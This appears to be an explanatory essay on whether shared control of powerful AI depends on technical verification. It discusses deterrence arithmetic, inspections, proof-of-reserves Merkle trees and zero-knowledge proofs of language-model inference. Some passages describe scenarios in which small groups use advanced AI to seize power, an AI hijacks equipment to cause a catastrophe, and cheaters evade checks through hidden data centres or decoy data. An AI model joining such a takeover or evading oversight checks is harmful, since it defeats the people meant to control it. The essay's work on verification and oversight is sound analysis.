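# Does Decentralised Control of Powerful AI Require Technical Verification?

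## What decentralised control and verification mean

Control of AI is decentralised when no actor can decide alone how to build or use the most capable systems. Many people want control to stay divided among companies, states or citizens as these systems grow more powerful. Some argue that this is possible only if the parties can check each other by technical means, such as cryptographic proofs or chips that report what they have run. Others expect to rely mainly on institutions, inspectors and shared norms.

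Suppose two rival companies agree not to use more than a certain amount of computation to train a model. Neither can enter the other's data centre. If Company A announces that it has kept to the limit, Company B cannot tell whether this is true, because A would have said the same after breaking it. B could ask for A's logs, but A wrote them and could have falsified them, and accurate logs might reveal the training methods that A most wants to keep from a rival. If A is cheating, B's own restraint puts it at a disadvantage.

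*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between states into two problems. The first is checking whether the computing a party declares was what the party says it was. The second is finding out whether the party has undeclared computing, either in a hidden data centre or spread over many small collections of chips. A perfect record of one party's known data centre would not show the other party whether a second one exists. Even full knowledge of both would not show whether the agreed limit was sensible, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

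*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the worry behind the wish for divided control. Large projects have so far needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak. A small group with a big enough AI workforce could carry out such projects without needing or persuading so many people, and the first developer to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody can close. This is uncertain, and 80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay spread out by default, for example that runaway progress never comes, or that competition keeps good models widely available.

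### Three forms of decentralised control

The phrase covers three arrangements that have little in common beyond the absence of a single master.

Under *independent development*, several companies or states each build and run their own systems, as A and B do, without needing anyone's permission. If the developers want a common rule, they have to agree on one, and each is then unsure whether the others are following it.

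Under *joint control*, several parties must approve what happens to one system or one stock of chips. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives an example in *d/acc*, an essay about technology that favours defence and spreads power. Industrial AI chips would carry a component that lets them run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign once a week. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the bodies could authorise all the chips or none.

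Under *public possession*, a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Control is spread because nobody can recall the copies.

These forms can conflict. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, recommends in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that middle powers pool their money and expertise in shared programmes, an approach some call a "CERN for AI". They would gain a share in a large programme, but there would be fewer separate national projects.

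### Where the machines are and who commands them

The most useful vocabulary here comes from blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Buterin (2016) argued that blockchain designers and AI safety researchers face the same basic problem of regulating a complex and clever system with a simple and dumb one. In *The Meaning of Decentralization*, Buterin (2017) distinguished three meanings of "decentralisation".

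Architectural decentralisation depends on how many physical computers make up a system and how many can break down before it stops. Political decentralisation depends on how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. A system is logically decentralised if, when it is cut in half, users included, both halves carry on as independent units. A traditional corporation is centralised in all three senses. A blockchain has many computers and many controllers but only one agreed ledger, so it is logically centralised. The example closest to AI is the content delivery network, which serves web pages from machines in many places, all controlled by one company.

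AI training could also be spread across many sites while control stays with one company. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. A company that trained a model across ten sites in ten countries would still keep all of its control. Control can also be shared when the hardware is in one place. Buterin gives the example of parliaments, which meet in one chamber without the people who maintain it gaining much power over the votes. A single data centre under joint control would be similar, if the arrangement worked.

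*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, a reply to Buterin from the venture-capital firm a16z, argues that only the political sense of "decentralisation" is useful, since computer science already has terms such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural sense. That seems right for the question of who controls AI, but architecture still matters indirectly. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who broke a ban on large training runs would probably try to hide it, perhaps by spreading the run over modest sites of, say, 5,000 chips each.

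Counting controllers is difficult because parties that appear separate may coordinate or depend on the same supplier. Buterin doubts that Bitcoin's miners act independently when people with 90 per cent of the network's mining power can appear together at one conference. He also imagines a case in which one company makes most of the mining hardware and is bribed or threatened into building in a way to shut it down. AI developers that all bought their chips from one maker would have the same weakness. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a nine-seat council oversees American AI. One company holds only three seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, its systems and those of a second company are steering every major decision.

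The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to Miailhe in The Korea Times in September 2026. He names no source, so these figures are rough. Even so, AI computing capacity is much more concentrated than economic output. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and Miailhe refers to twelve leading AI companies. But a government has legal power over the companies on its territory. Scher and Thiergart note that the US government could control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least for a time, if export controls on chips and very strong security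 preserved the American lead. In that case, the number of independent controllers might be closer to one than twelve.

### Verification, transparency, trust and enforcement

In arms control, verification usually means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. This is the definition in *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls the party that makes a claim about its own conduct the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier, terms taken from computer science. A and B each act as prover when they say they have kept the limit. How much equipment the verifier needs depends on how visible the conduct is. Harack observes that parents need no special tools to learn whether a child has brushed its teeth, whereas governments had to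 build many to control nuclear arms, because a nuclear state's conduct is secret and sometimes disguised. He considers AI closer to the nuclear case.

Technical verification is narrower. It establishes a fact about a computation or a machine without relying on the prover's word, for example through a mathematical proof or a signed report from a chip. This definition excludes much of what verifiers do. Of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, three use hardware (features built into AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors for things like power use) and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). The two kinds overlap, as when an inspector reads a power meter, and neither provides certainty. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, and the United Nations panel warned that some violations involving such dual-use goods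 may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit.

Transparency is disclosure by the prover. A company can disclose a great deal without verification, for example by publishing a long safety report that no outsider can confirm. Brundage and colleagues add that many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publication alone cannot establish whether a company deserves confidence. Verification can also work with very little transparency. Harack describes methods by which one party runs an agreed program on its secret data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. In the example of the two companies, B would learn only that A had stayed under the limit.

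Trust is the hardest of the four words to define. Buterin defines it as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people", and by that definition no verification eliminates it. If a chip reports what A has run, B no longer relies on A's word but still relies on whoever designed and made the chip. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies partly by how much the auditor must assume. At the lowest of their four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

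In a second, more everyday sense, trust is a relation between people, or between people and institutions, as *Trust in blockchain-based systems* (Becker and Bodó, 2021) describes it. Verification can produce this kind of trust, and the foreword to the United Nations report makes this claim about states. So the claims that verification replaces trust and that it builds trust may both be right.

Enforcement prevents a breach or penalises it. B might prove publicly that A had broken the limit and still have no remedy. Baker and colleagues regard verification as essential to timely enforcement, and note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate with checks as a sign of a breach, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Enforcement is also possible without verification. Withholding the weekly signatures in Buterin's proposal could halt every industrial AI chip in the world without revealing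 what any of them had been computing. Where one mechanism both verifies and enforces, Baker and colleagues urge caution and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### How many have to behave well

In *Trust Models* (2020), Buterin proposes comparing systems that depend on other people's conduct by how many participants have to behave as expected, and out of how many. He also considers what motives they would need and how badly the system fails if they behave otherwise. A "1 of 1" system depends entirely on one actor. Blockchains need an honest majority, which he writes as "N/2 of N". A "1 of N" system works as long as any one participant is honest. Buterin considers this much closer to needing no trust than to needing a majority, because a user can leave a bad participant for another. An "N of N" system, which he calls dystopian, needs every participant to behave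 as expected and has no backup.

Applied to AI, the count depends on which failure one fears, even within a single arrangement:

| Arrangement | Failure | Who must behave well to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers under a training limit | One of them secretly exceeds the limit | All of them (N of N) |
| Rival developers with no common limit | Users have nowhere to go but one bad supplier | Any one alternative supplier (1 of N) |
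| Chips that need three signatures a week | The chips keep running when they should stop | Any one signatory, by refusing (1 of 3) |
| Chips that need three signatures a week | The chips stop when they should run | All three signatories (3 of 3) |
| A model in public possession | Someone cuts off a user who has a copy and the hardware | Nobody else (0 of N) |
| A model in public possession | Someone puts the model to harmful use | Every holder (N of N) |

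The agreement between A and B is therefore the kind Buterin likes least. One secret breach defeats it, and each party has a commercial reason to commit one. A market with several suppliers depends far less on any one party keeping its word.

### The thesis in two strengths

The claim that decentralised control requires technical verification can mean that no decentralised arrangement lasts without it (the strong version) or only that some arrangements need it (the weak version). Advocates do not always make clear which they mean. Scher and Thiergart write that international agreements on such a high-stakes technology must be backed by verification, which sounds like the strong version. But they count physical inspection as verification, and they stress that access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Their argument therefore supports verification in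 general, and technical verification only where inspectors cannot do the job.

One lasting counterexample would refute the strong version, and today's AI industry is an obvious candidate. Its several independent developers have hardly any technical means of checking each other. A defender could reply that these developers are under no common limit, so there is little to check, and that a few years of commercial rivalry do not show that control will stay divided once AI can do most of the work of a company or an army. Whether the industry is a counterexample depends largely on how long an arrangement must hold to count as lasting, which the strong version leaves undefined. The weak version is easier to support because it requires only one arrangement that technical verification would save and that inspectors, whistleblowers and ordinary politics would not.

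The need for technical verification may well differ between the three forms. Independent developers may need no proof from each other until they agree on a limit. After that, a single hidden breach is enough to undo the agreement. People who hold their own copy of a model need nobody's permission to run it, but they did not train it and may not know what its makers built into it. Under joint control, the parties know how each of them voted but have to find out whether the machine follows the result.

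## The argument that shared control needs technical proof

The agreement between Companies A and B is the kind of case in which technical verification looks most necessary. The general argument for it has five premises:

1. The parties distrust each other, and each can gain by breaking the rules.
2. Restraint lasts only if the parties detect breaches in time.
3. Computation leaves few outward traces and the parties have legitimate secrets, so ordinary inspection cannot settle whether they are complying.
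4. Technical methods can show compliance without exposing the secrets.
5. Without such methods, the outcome is either a race or a central authority.

Anyone who accepts all five premises, and wants neither a race nor a central authority, has to accept that shared control needs technical verification. But the premises come from writers with quite different aims, and some are much stronger than others.

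### Where the premises come from

Distrust is easiest to see between states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. Buterin supports the other half of premise 1. He argues that holding a technology back is unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most, in ways they can plausibly deny, gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far, but does not expect such strategies to work forever.

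Events in September 2026 bear him out to some extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety could catch up. Alberto's newsletter piece *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how the two governments reacted. President Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. That suspicion had some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that no slowdown should let the country overtake the United States and its allies.

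Premises 2, 3 and 4 appear in *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an essay from 2026. It compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back but each does better by cheating. Where laws are ineffective, the essay proposes making detection likely and early enough that cheaters expect to lose. Detection is harder because companies and governments have real secrets to protect, such as intellectual property and strategic assets. For instance, a cloud provider may promise not to train AI on its customers' data. A purpose-built machine with access to the training data and saved copies of the model could check the promise and disclose only whether the provider had kept it.

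Nuclear disarmament offers a physical precedent. In 2014, researchers at Princeton demonstrated a way to compare a warhead due for dismantling with another that both sides accept as genuine. They pass neutrons through the two objects and compare the results in bubble detectors. An inspector can confirm that the objects match without measuring the secret design of either.

The race half of premise 5 comes from Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop without a meaningful enforcement mechanism. The central-authority half comes from Buterin, who expects the strongest to rule wherever attack is easier than defence.

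### How likely detection has to be

Suppose A gains G if it breaks the limit and nobody notices, and loses S if B catches it. Let p be the probability that B catches it. Compared with keeping the limit, A can expect cheating to bring it

(1 − p)G − pS.

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, only when

p > G / (G + S).

With G = 10 and S = 5, p must exceed 10/15, or about 0.67. If a breach would give A a lasting lead, nobody could do much to punish it, so S would be smaller. If S falls to 1, p must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. If S falls to zero, A loses nothing by breaching, even if detection is certain. These figures are only illustrations, and G and S would be very hard to estimate for a real agreement.

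S could plausibly become small. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* observes that the top AI companies have been within a few months of each other in capability. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a far larger gap in capability. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's systems for protection against those systems. A government in that position would have trouble punishing the company for anything.

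The condition also holds only if a cheater who is caught forfeits the gain. If G = 10, S = 5 and A keeps half the gain, A gets 5 from the breach and loses 5 in punishment, so it ends up where it started even if B was certain to catch it. If A keeps the whole gain, it comes out 5 ahead despite being caught. A verification system that never misses a breach could therefore still fail to deter A if its reports arrive six months late, after A has secured the gain. Premise 2 may well be true, but restraint requires more than detection, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who treats detection as the main problem.

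B can get p high enough with relatively few checks, however large the data centre is. Suppose A's breach shows up in 1 per cent of its records and B inspects records at random. The chance that n checks all miss it is 0.99 to the power n, so B needs 110 checks to raise p to about 0.67 and 239 to raise it to about 0.91.

But this works only for records that B can sample. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* warns that a prover who picks the data can supply decoys, so the verifier must also keep track of where the hardware is and where the secret data arise. Records from a hidden data centre would not be in the sample. If B has an even chance of finding such a centre, p is 0.5 for a cheater who uses one, whatever B does at the declared sites. A sensible cheater would choose the route with the lowest p, so the formula should use that value.

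The best objection to premise 1 is that G can also change. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that if the technology is as dangerous as its makers claim, competition between great powers is suicidally reckless. A party that believed this would subtract the danger to itself from the gain. If G fell from 10 to 2 while S stayed at 5, a detection probability of 0.29 would be enough. If G fell below zero, A would keep to the limit even without monitoring.

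Shared fear could therefore partly replace verification, but only if each party felt it and believed that the other did too. Alberto describes a fearful industry facing fearless governments, which suggests that this condition is not met at present, though a bad enough accident could change that.

### Secrets, and who can be shown what

Premise 3 is too strong as stated. Amodei's plan would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company, so that they could check whether it follows the practices it claims to. He expects this "verifiability" to help companies coordinate. The evaluators are people, and they would see much that the company keeps from its rivals. According to Alberto, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, would admit evaluators too.

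Companies under one legal system can give evaluators this access partly because a court can punish those who leak. The premise is more convincing for the United States and China, because it is hard to imagine either government giving such access to people the other would believe.

Premise 4 is true in principle, but mostly not yet in practice for the largest systems. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* describes them as ready for use only when the confidential data are small in volume, an algorithm can interpret the data, and the parties already know that the data are authentic. The training data of a frontier model are far too large, and the parties often don't already know that they are authentic.

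One reader of the essay doubted that anyone could prove the cloud provider's promise this way, because the proof would have to cover too much hidden data. The same reader called the essay's financial example, in which an exchange proves its customers' balances, "very, very much easy mode". The essay also proposes purpose-built machines that inspect data on site, though it describes them as a difficult engineering problem.

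Any such method may also work only for a limited time. Buterin estimates that what is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. Checks on large data centres would then miss the activity they were designed to catch, so he regards controls on hardware as a way to gain time.

Buterin also argues that the methods should be open to examination. He accepts that a closed system may be perfectly secure, but says it cannot give "common knowledge of security" to parties who distrust each other. A fact is common knowledge when every party knows it, every party knows that the others know it, and so on.

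Suppose A builds a sealed monitoring device that works as A claims. A's engineers know this, but B cannot open the device and has only A's word. Even if B guesses correctly that the device works, A cannot be sure that B trusts it, and must consider that B may be secretly training a larger model as insurance. The agreement could therefore collapse even though the device works.

When people cannot examine something for themselves, they judge it by who built it. They accept a chip from an ally but reject an identical one from a rival. Buterin sees this attitude in export controls on AI hardware, which he describes as trusting one's own side and not the other. Only allies can share control on that basis.

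The deterrence condition gives another reason for openness, because A is restrained by its own estimate of p. Suppose B has a spy in A's data centre and a 95 per cent chance of catching a breach, but A puts the chance at 30 per cent. A will cheat and probably be caught, and both sides would have been better off if A had known the real chance. An open method lets them work out roughly the same figure. But a cheater can also use it to find gaps, which is one reason intelligence services keep their methods secret. Openness therefore suits some kinds of checking much better than others.

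A published chip design does not prove that the installed chip matches it. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* acknowledges the problem of who verifies the verifier. It proposes combining code that both sides can audit, several independent mechanisms that a cheater would have to defeat together, and physical or cryptographic features that make tampering detectable. This spreads the remaining trust over more parties.

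### Is refusing a harmless check a confession?

*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, which counts companies and governments as "machines", concludes from premise 4 that refusing a check is a confession if the check demonstrably reveals nothing the machine has a legitimate reason to withhold. The essay anticipates the comparison with the authoritarian slogan that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear, and replies that people have privacy rights and machines do not. The distinction is fair, but a company's servers also hold its users' private conversations, so the check has to protect those users as well.

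The main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after secretly spending billions of dollars of its customers' deposits. Exchanges had claimed that they could not prove they held their customers' money without exposing private data and trading strategies. A method called proof of reserves lets them prove it without exposing either. An exchange combines all its customers' balances into a single cryptographic fingerprint, each customer can check that their own balance is included, and the exchange shows that it holds enough assets to match. Kraken, another exchange, adopted the method, but FTX ignored it.

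At the time, FTX's silence was strong evidence of insolvency only if few solvent exchanges were also silent, however damning it looks in hindsight. The essay has no figure for how many were. Suppose that 20 companies out of 100 are cheating and that all 20 refuse a check. If 8 of the 80 honest companies also refuse, out of caution, then 20 of the 28 that refuse are cheating, or 71 per cent. If 40 of the honest companies refuse, the share falls to a third. Refusal is still evidence in that case, since it raises the probability of cheating from 20 per cent to 33, but most of the companies that refuse are honest.

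Honest parties do have a reason to refuse a check. Another reader of the essay pointed out that a sufficiently paranoid organisation will see any outsider with access to its systems as a security risk, whatever the access is for. The risk may be small and worth taking, but in many cases those who propose the check must show this. An AI company whose most valuable asset fits on a few storage drives has good reason to be paranoid. The argument therefore depends mostly on the word "demonstrably", and nobody can yet demonstrate that checks on frontier AI training meet that standard.

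The essay also makes a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. Where no safe check exists yet, one sign of bad faith is that a powerful organisation shows no interest in helping to build one. Another is that it insists a method cannot work when others can easily show that it does. The reader who raised the security objection agreed that unwillingness to engage with such attempts is a warning sign. Companies and governments could meet this weaker standard now, for example by lending engineers to a test, and a security department's caution would not by itself count as bad faith.

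### A race, a central authority or something else

The argument needs Premise 5 to show that verification is necessary rather than merely desirable. Buterin comes closest to defending this premise with his philosophy of d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology while favouring technologies that defend over those that harm, and those that spread power over those that concentrate it. He links these aims because he thinks decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

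He explains the philosophy partly by imagining it with one element missing. Decentralised progress without attention to defence may prevent one group's dictatorship, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or that someone will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. Defence without decentralisation means relying on a central authority that may be dangerous. If people give up acceleration, they lose the benefits of growth, and those who cheat get ahead.

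Buterin illustrates the alternative with an imagined disease outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices test the air for the virus, and thousands of people and devices contribute data, which zero-knowledge proofs and other techniques keep private. People's own AI assistants can check the formal proofs that this protection works. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. These precautions and widespread air filtering are enough to end the outbreak.

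Technical verification helps by letting strangers pool sensitive data, but air filters and masks provide most of the protection. In the deterrence condition, verification raises p, whereas good defences lower G, because a virus that hardly spreads is of little use to an attacker. So d/acc gives premise 5 less support than it first appears to. In Buterin's argument, weak defence leads to a race or a central authority, and verification is only one of several ways to strengthen defence.

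It is less clear what would lower the gain from a six-month lead in AI research. Buterin says the most compelling objection to his original essay is that superintelligence might arrive before the defences do. His first response is legal liability, which raises S in the formula. He would place it mainly on users of AI, but also on companies that deploy or develop it, and perhaps on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. He concedes that liability does not apply to militaries. If something stronger were necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. His weekly signatures are meant to provide that ability.

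Some people would choose a central authority even if verification were available. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks). She takes no position on whether it should, but she describes several reasons for doing so. Private companies develop powerful AI with very little government oversight. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that without government help these companies may be unable to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Planned Obsolescence adds that keeping several companies level tightens the race and leaves each of them less time to make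 its systems controllable.

A single project would end the race inside one country, but it would still need checks. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends internal auditors, a separate team to monitor risk, and a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. She also wants plans for dealing with an internal power grab and a dedicated effort to develop verification for agreements with other countries. A government that centralised to avoid the difficulty of verification would face that difficulty again as soon as it wanted a deal with a foreign rival.

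Buterin replies to the centralisers that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples come from Covid. He argues that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. These examples are not very strong, because the origin of the virus is disputed and the delay shows that a central body can be wrong, but not that it will abuse its power.

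Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a better case for Buterin's conclusion. A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to hack into military robots or plan a takeover, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. A head of state could attempt such a takeover. In an earlier essay quoted by Unchained, Buterin also doubted that the dominant technological power "will reliably be one of the good guys".

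Buterin applies the same doubt to Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win a decisive lead and then, in effect, force China to accept limits on its computing. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation. If limits are necessary, he would rather apply them to everyone equally and do the hard work of cooperating.

Checking can also create a milder form of central authority. *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, an essay on internet security, argues that a party whom every user of a system must trust comes to decide who may take part. Its example is Verisign, an early issuer of the certificates that websites need for secure connections. Verisign could charge several hundred dollars for each certificate. An AI agreement that relied on a single inspectorate might have the same problem on a much larger scale, and this is one of the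 better arguments for proofs that anyone can check.

But there are alternatives to a race and a central authority. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, points to centuries of thinking about checks and balances. She suggests, among other things, making sure that several branches of government have the best AI systems, which would divide control inside a state without cryptography. A reader of *The Adolescence of Technology* questioned Amodei's pessimism about cooperation with authoritarian countries. The reader argued that a substantial slowdown might be unprecedented, but so is the technology, and that predicting whether countries could cooperate seems about as hard as predicting whether developers can make AI safe.

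Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limiting access to models and chips without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards smugglers, foreign suppliers and unmonitored machines. The result is neither an open race nor effective central control, because the activity moves out of sight. He notes that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

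His preferred solution does include technical verification. Developers would keep publishing their models' weights, while chips that can report what they are running would help monitor compliance. But he matches five threats, from sanctions evasion to weapons misuse, with possible remedies and concludes that no single kind of remedy covers them all. Chips can help expose a forbidden use, but someone still has to investigate it, and a court has to be able to hold the user liable.

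## Cryptographic proofs of what an AI computation did

The simplest tool for checking a computation is the hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If Company A publishes the hash of its training log on Monday and gives an inspector the log on Friday, the inspector can hash the log and compare the two hashes to see whether A altered it after Monday.

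The published hash is a commitment. It fixes the data without revealing them, provided outsiders cannot guess them. Anyone who knows that a file contains only a whole number below a million can hash every possibility and look for a match. The committing party therefore adds a long random number to the data before hashing, and discloses that number only when it opens the commitment. A could still commit to a false log, but it cannot rewrite the log after learning which entries the inspector wants to see. Nearly every method below depends on this.

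### Four accounts and a hidden debt

Proof of reserves, the method that FTX ignored, arranges commitments in a Merkle tree. Suppose an exchange has four customers:

```
               root: 100
              /         \
        node: 50       node: 50
        /     \        /      \
    Ana 40  Ben 10  Chloe 30  Dev 20
```

The exchange hashes each account. It then hashes Ana's and Ben's entries together to make a node with the subtotal 50, and does the same for Chloe and Dev. Finally, it hashes the two nodes together to make the root, which it publishes with the total of 100. To check his account, Ben needs only Ana's entry and the node for Chloe and Dev. He recomputes the root from these and his own balance, and compares it with the published one. Each level halves the number of nodes, so in a tree of a million accounts he would need about 20 hashes.

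If the exchange left Dev out, the total would fall to 80, and nobody would discover this unless Dev checked. If 5 per cent of customers check and the exchange omits 100 accounts at random, the chance that nobody notices is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6 per cent. A dishonest exchange could improve its chances by omitting dormant accounts, whose owners are less likely to check.

In this simple version, Ben learns Ana's balance, and the exchange could shrink the total by inventing a customer with a balance of minus 50. A zero-knowledge proof fixes both problems because it can show Ben that no balance is negative and that the total is right without revealing anyone else's balance.

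The exchange must also show that it controls at least 100 coins, usually by signing a message with the keys to its wallets. But suppose it also owes a bank 60 coins. The loan is not a customer balance, so it does not appear in the tree, and the exchange passes with 100 coins against debts of 160. It could also borrow coins for the check and return them the next day. The method might well have exposed FTX, but it compares the coins only with the debts that the exchange chose to list.

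### How a model's output becomes provable

Someone who uses a hosted AI model normally relies on the provider's claim about which model answered. The provider can prove this claim by first publishing a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. With each reply, it then sends a proof that the committed model produces this text from this prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights and with far less computation than running the model.

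The provider has to turn the model into arithmetic that a verifier can test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing the model into linear and nonlinear parts. The linear parts, mostly multiplications of large matrices, become equations. For the nonlinear parts, such as exponentials, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The provider runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to the record. It then has to show that all these values, possibly hundreds of billions of them, satisfy the equations.

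Random tests make it quick to check a matrix multiplication. Suppose a matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) and the input is (5, 6), so the correct output is (16, 39). The verifier picks two random numbers, such as 7 and 2, and uses them to combine the claimed outputs, getting 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190. It then combines the rows of the matrix with the same numbers to get (20, 15), and applies that to the input to get 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190, which matches. If the prover had claimed (16, 40), the first result would have been 192 and the test would have failed.

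This test is Freivalds' algorithm, which *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) adapts for language models. It saves no work on a single input. But multiplying two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, directly takes about a billion multiplications, while checking the product with this test takes about three million.

The prover must commit to its outputs before the random numbers exist. If it knew the numbers would be 7 and 2, it could claim the false outputs (18, 32), which also give 190. If it doesn't know the numbers, and each can take about two billion values, a false output passes about once in two billion attempts. In practice, the prover usually derives the numbers by hashing its own commitments, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

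Larger systems chain many similar tests, working backwards from the reply layer by layer until only claims about the prompt and the committed weights remain. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover masks the values it reveals with random ones.

The arithmetic in proof systems can let a prover pass with a false result. The numbers wrap around to zero at some prime, as hours do on a clock. With a prime of 7, 3 × 5 equals 1, so a prover could claim that the product is 1 and pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion, and some sums inside a language model reach half of that. Its proof therefore includes limits on the intermediate values, to rule out false results that pass only because the numbers wrap around.

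### What it costs to prove a reply

Not long ago, such proofs were hopelessly slow. *TopLoc* (2025) put the time needed to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by earlier methods at about 23 days, or roughly 17 minutes per token. Solberg's comparison of three systems shows how much this has changed:

| System | Model | Tokens covered | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
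|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds | Yes |

Differences between the GPUs account for some of the improvement. FlashProve's model also uses only about 17 billion parameters per token, so it is less of an advance over the others than its total of 400 billion suggests. Even so, it appears to be the largest model with reported proofs of this kind. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

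Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. The provider commits to the weights once for roughly 16 million requests, which takes 39 minutes.

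Most of the tokens in the headline speed of 110 tokens per second belong to prompts. By default, each proof checks only the next token after a prompt, although Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to speed. The 110 figure also depends on proving 24 requests together. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for a single request.

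Proving with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model with standard software. Solberg measures Sable's overhead at 41 to 50 times against his own software for running the model, but it is about 90 times against a faster standard program. A provider that proved every reply would therefore need many times its current number of GPUs.

But the provider does not have to prove every reply. If it commits to all of them and an outsider then picks one in a thousand for it to prove, the overhead falls to 7 to 9 per cent. A thousand such checks would almost certainly catch a provider that substituted a cheaper model for 1 per cent of a million replies.

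A bigger obstacle is that these systems do not prove the computation that providers normally run. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling, so a provider that honestly runs the same model twice on the same input can get slightly different results. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and then every later token may change.

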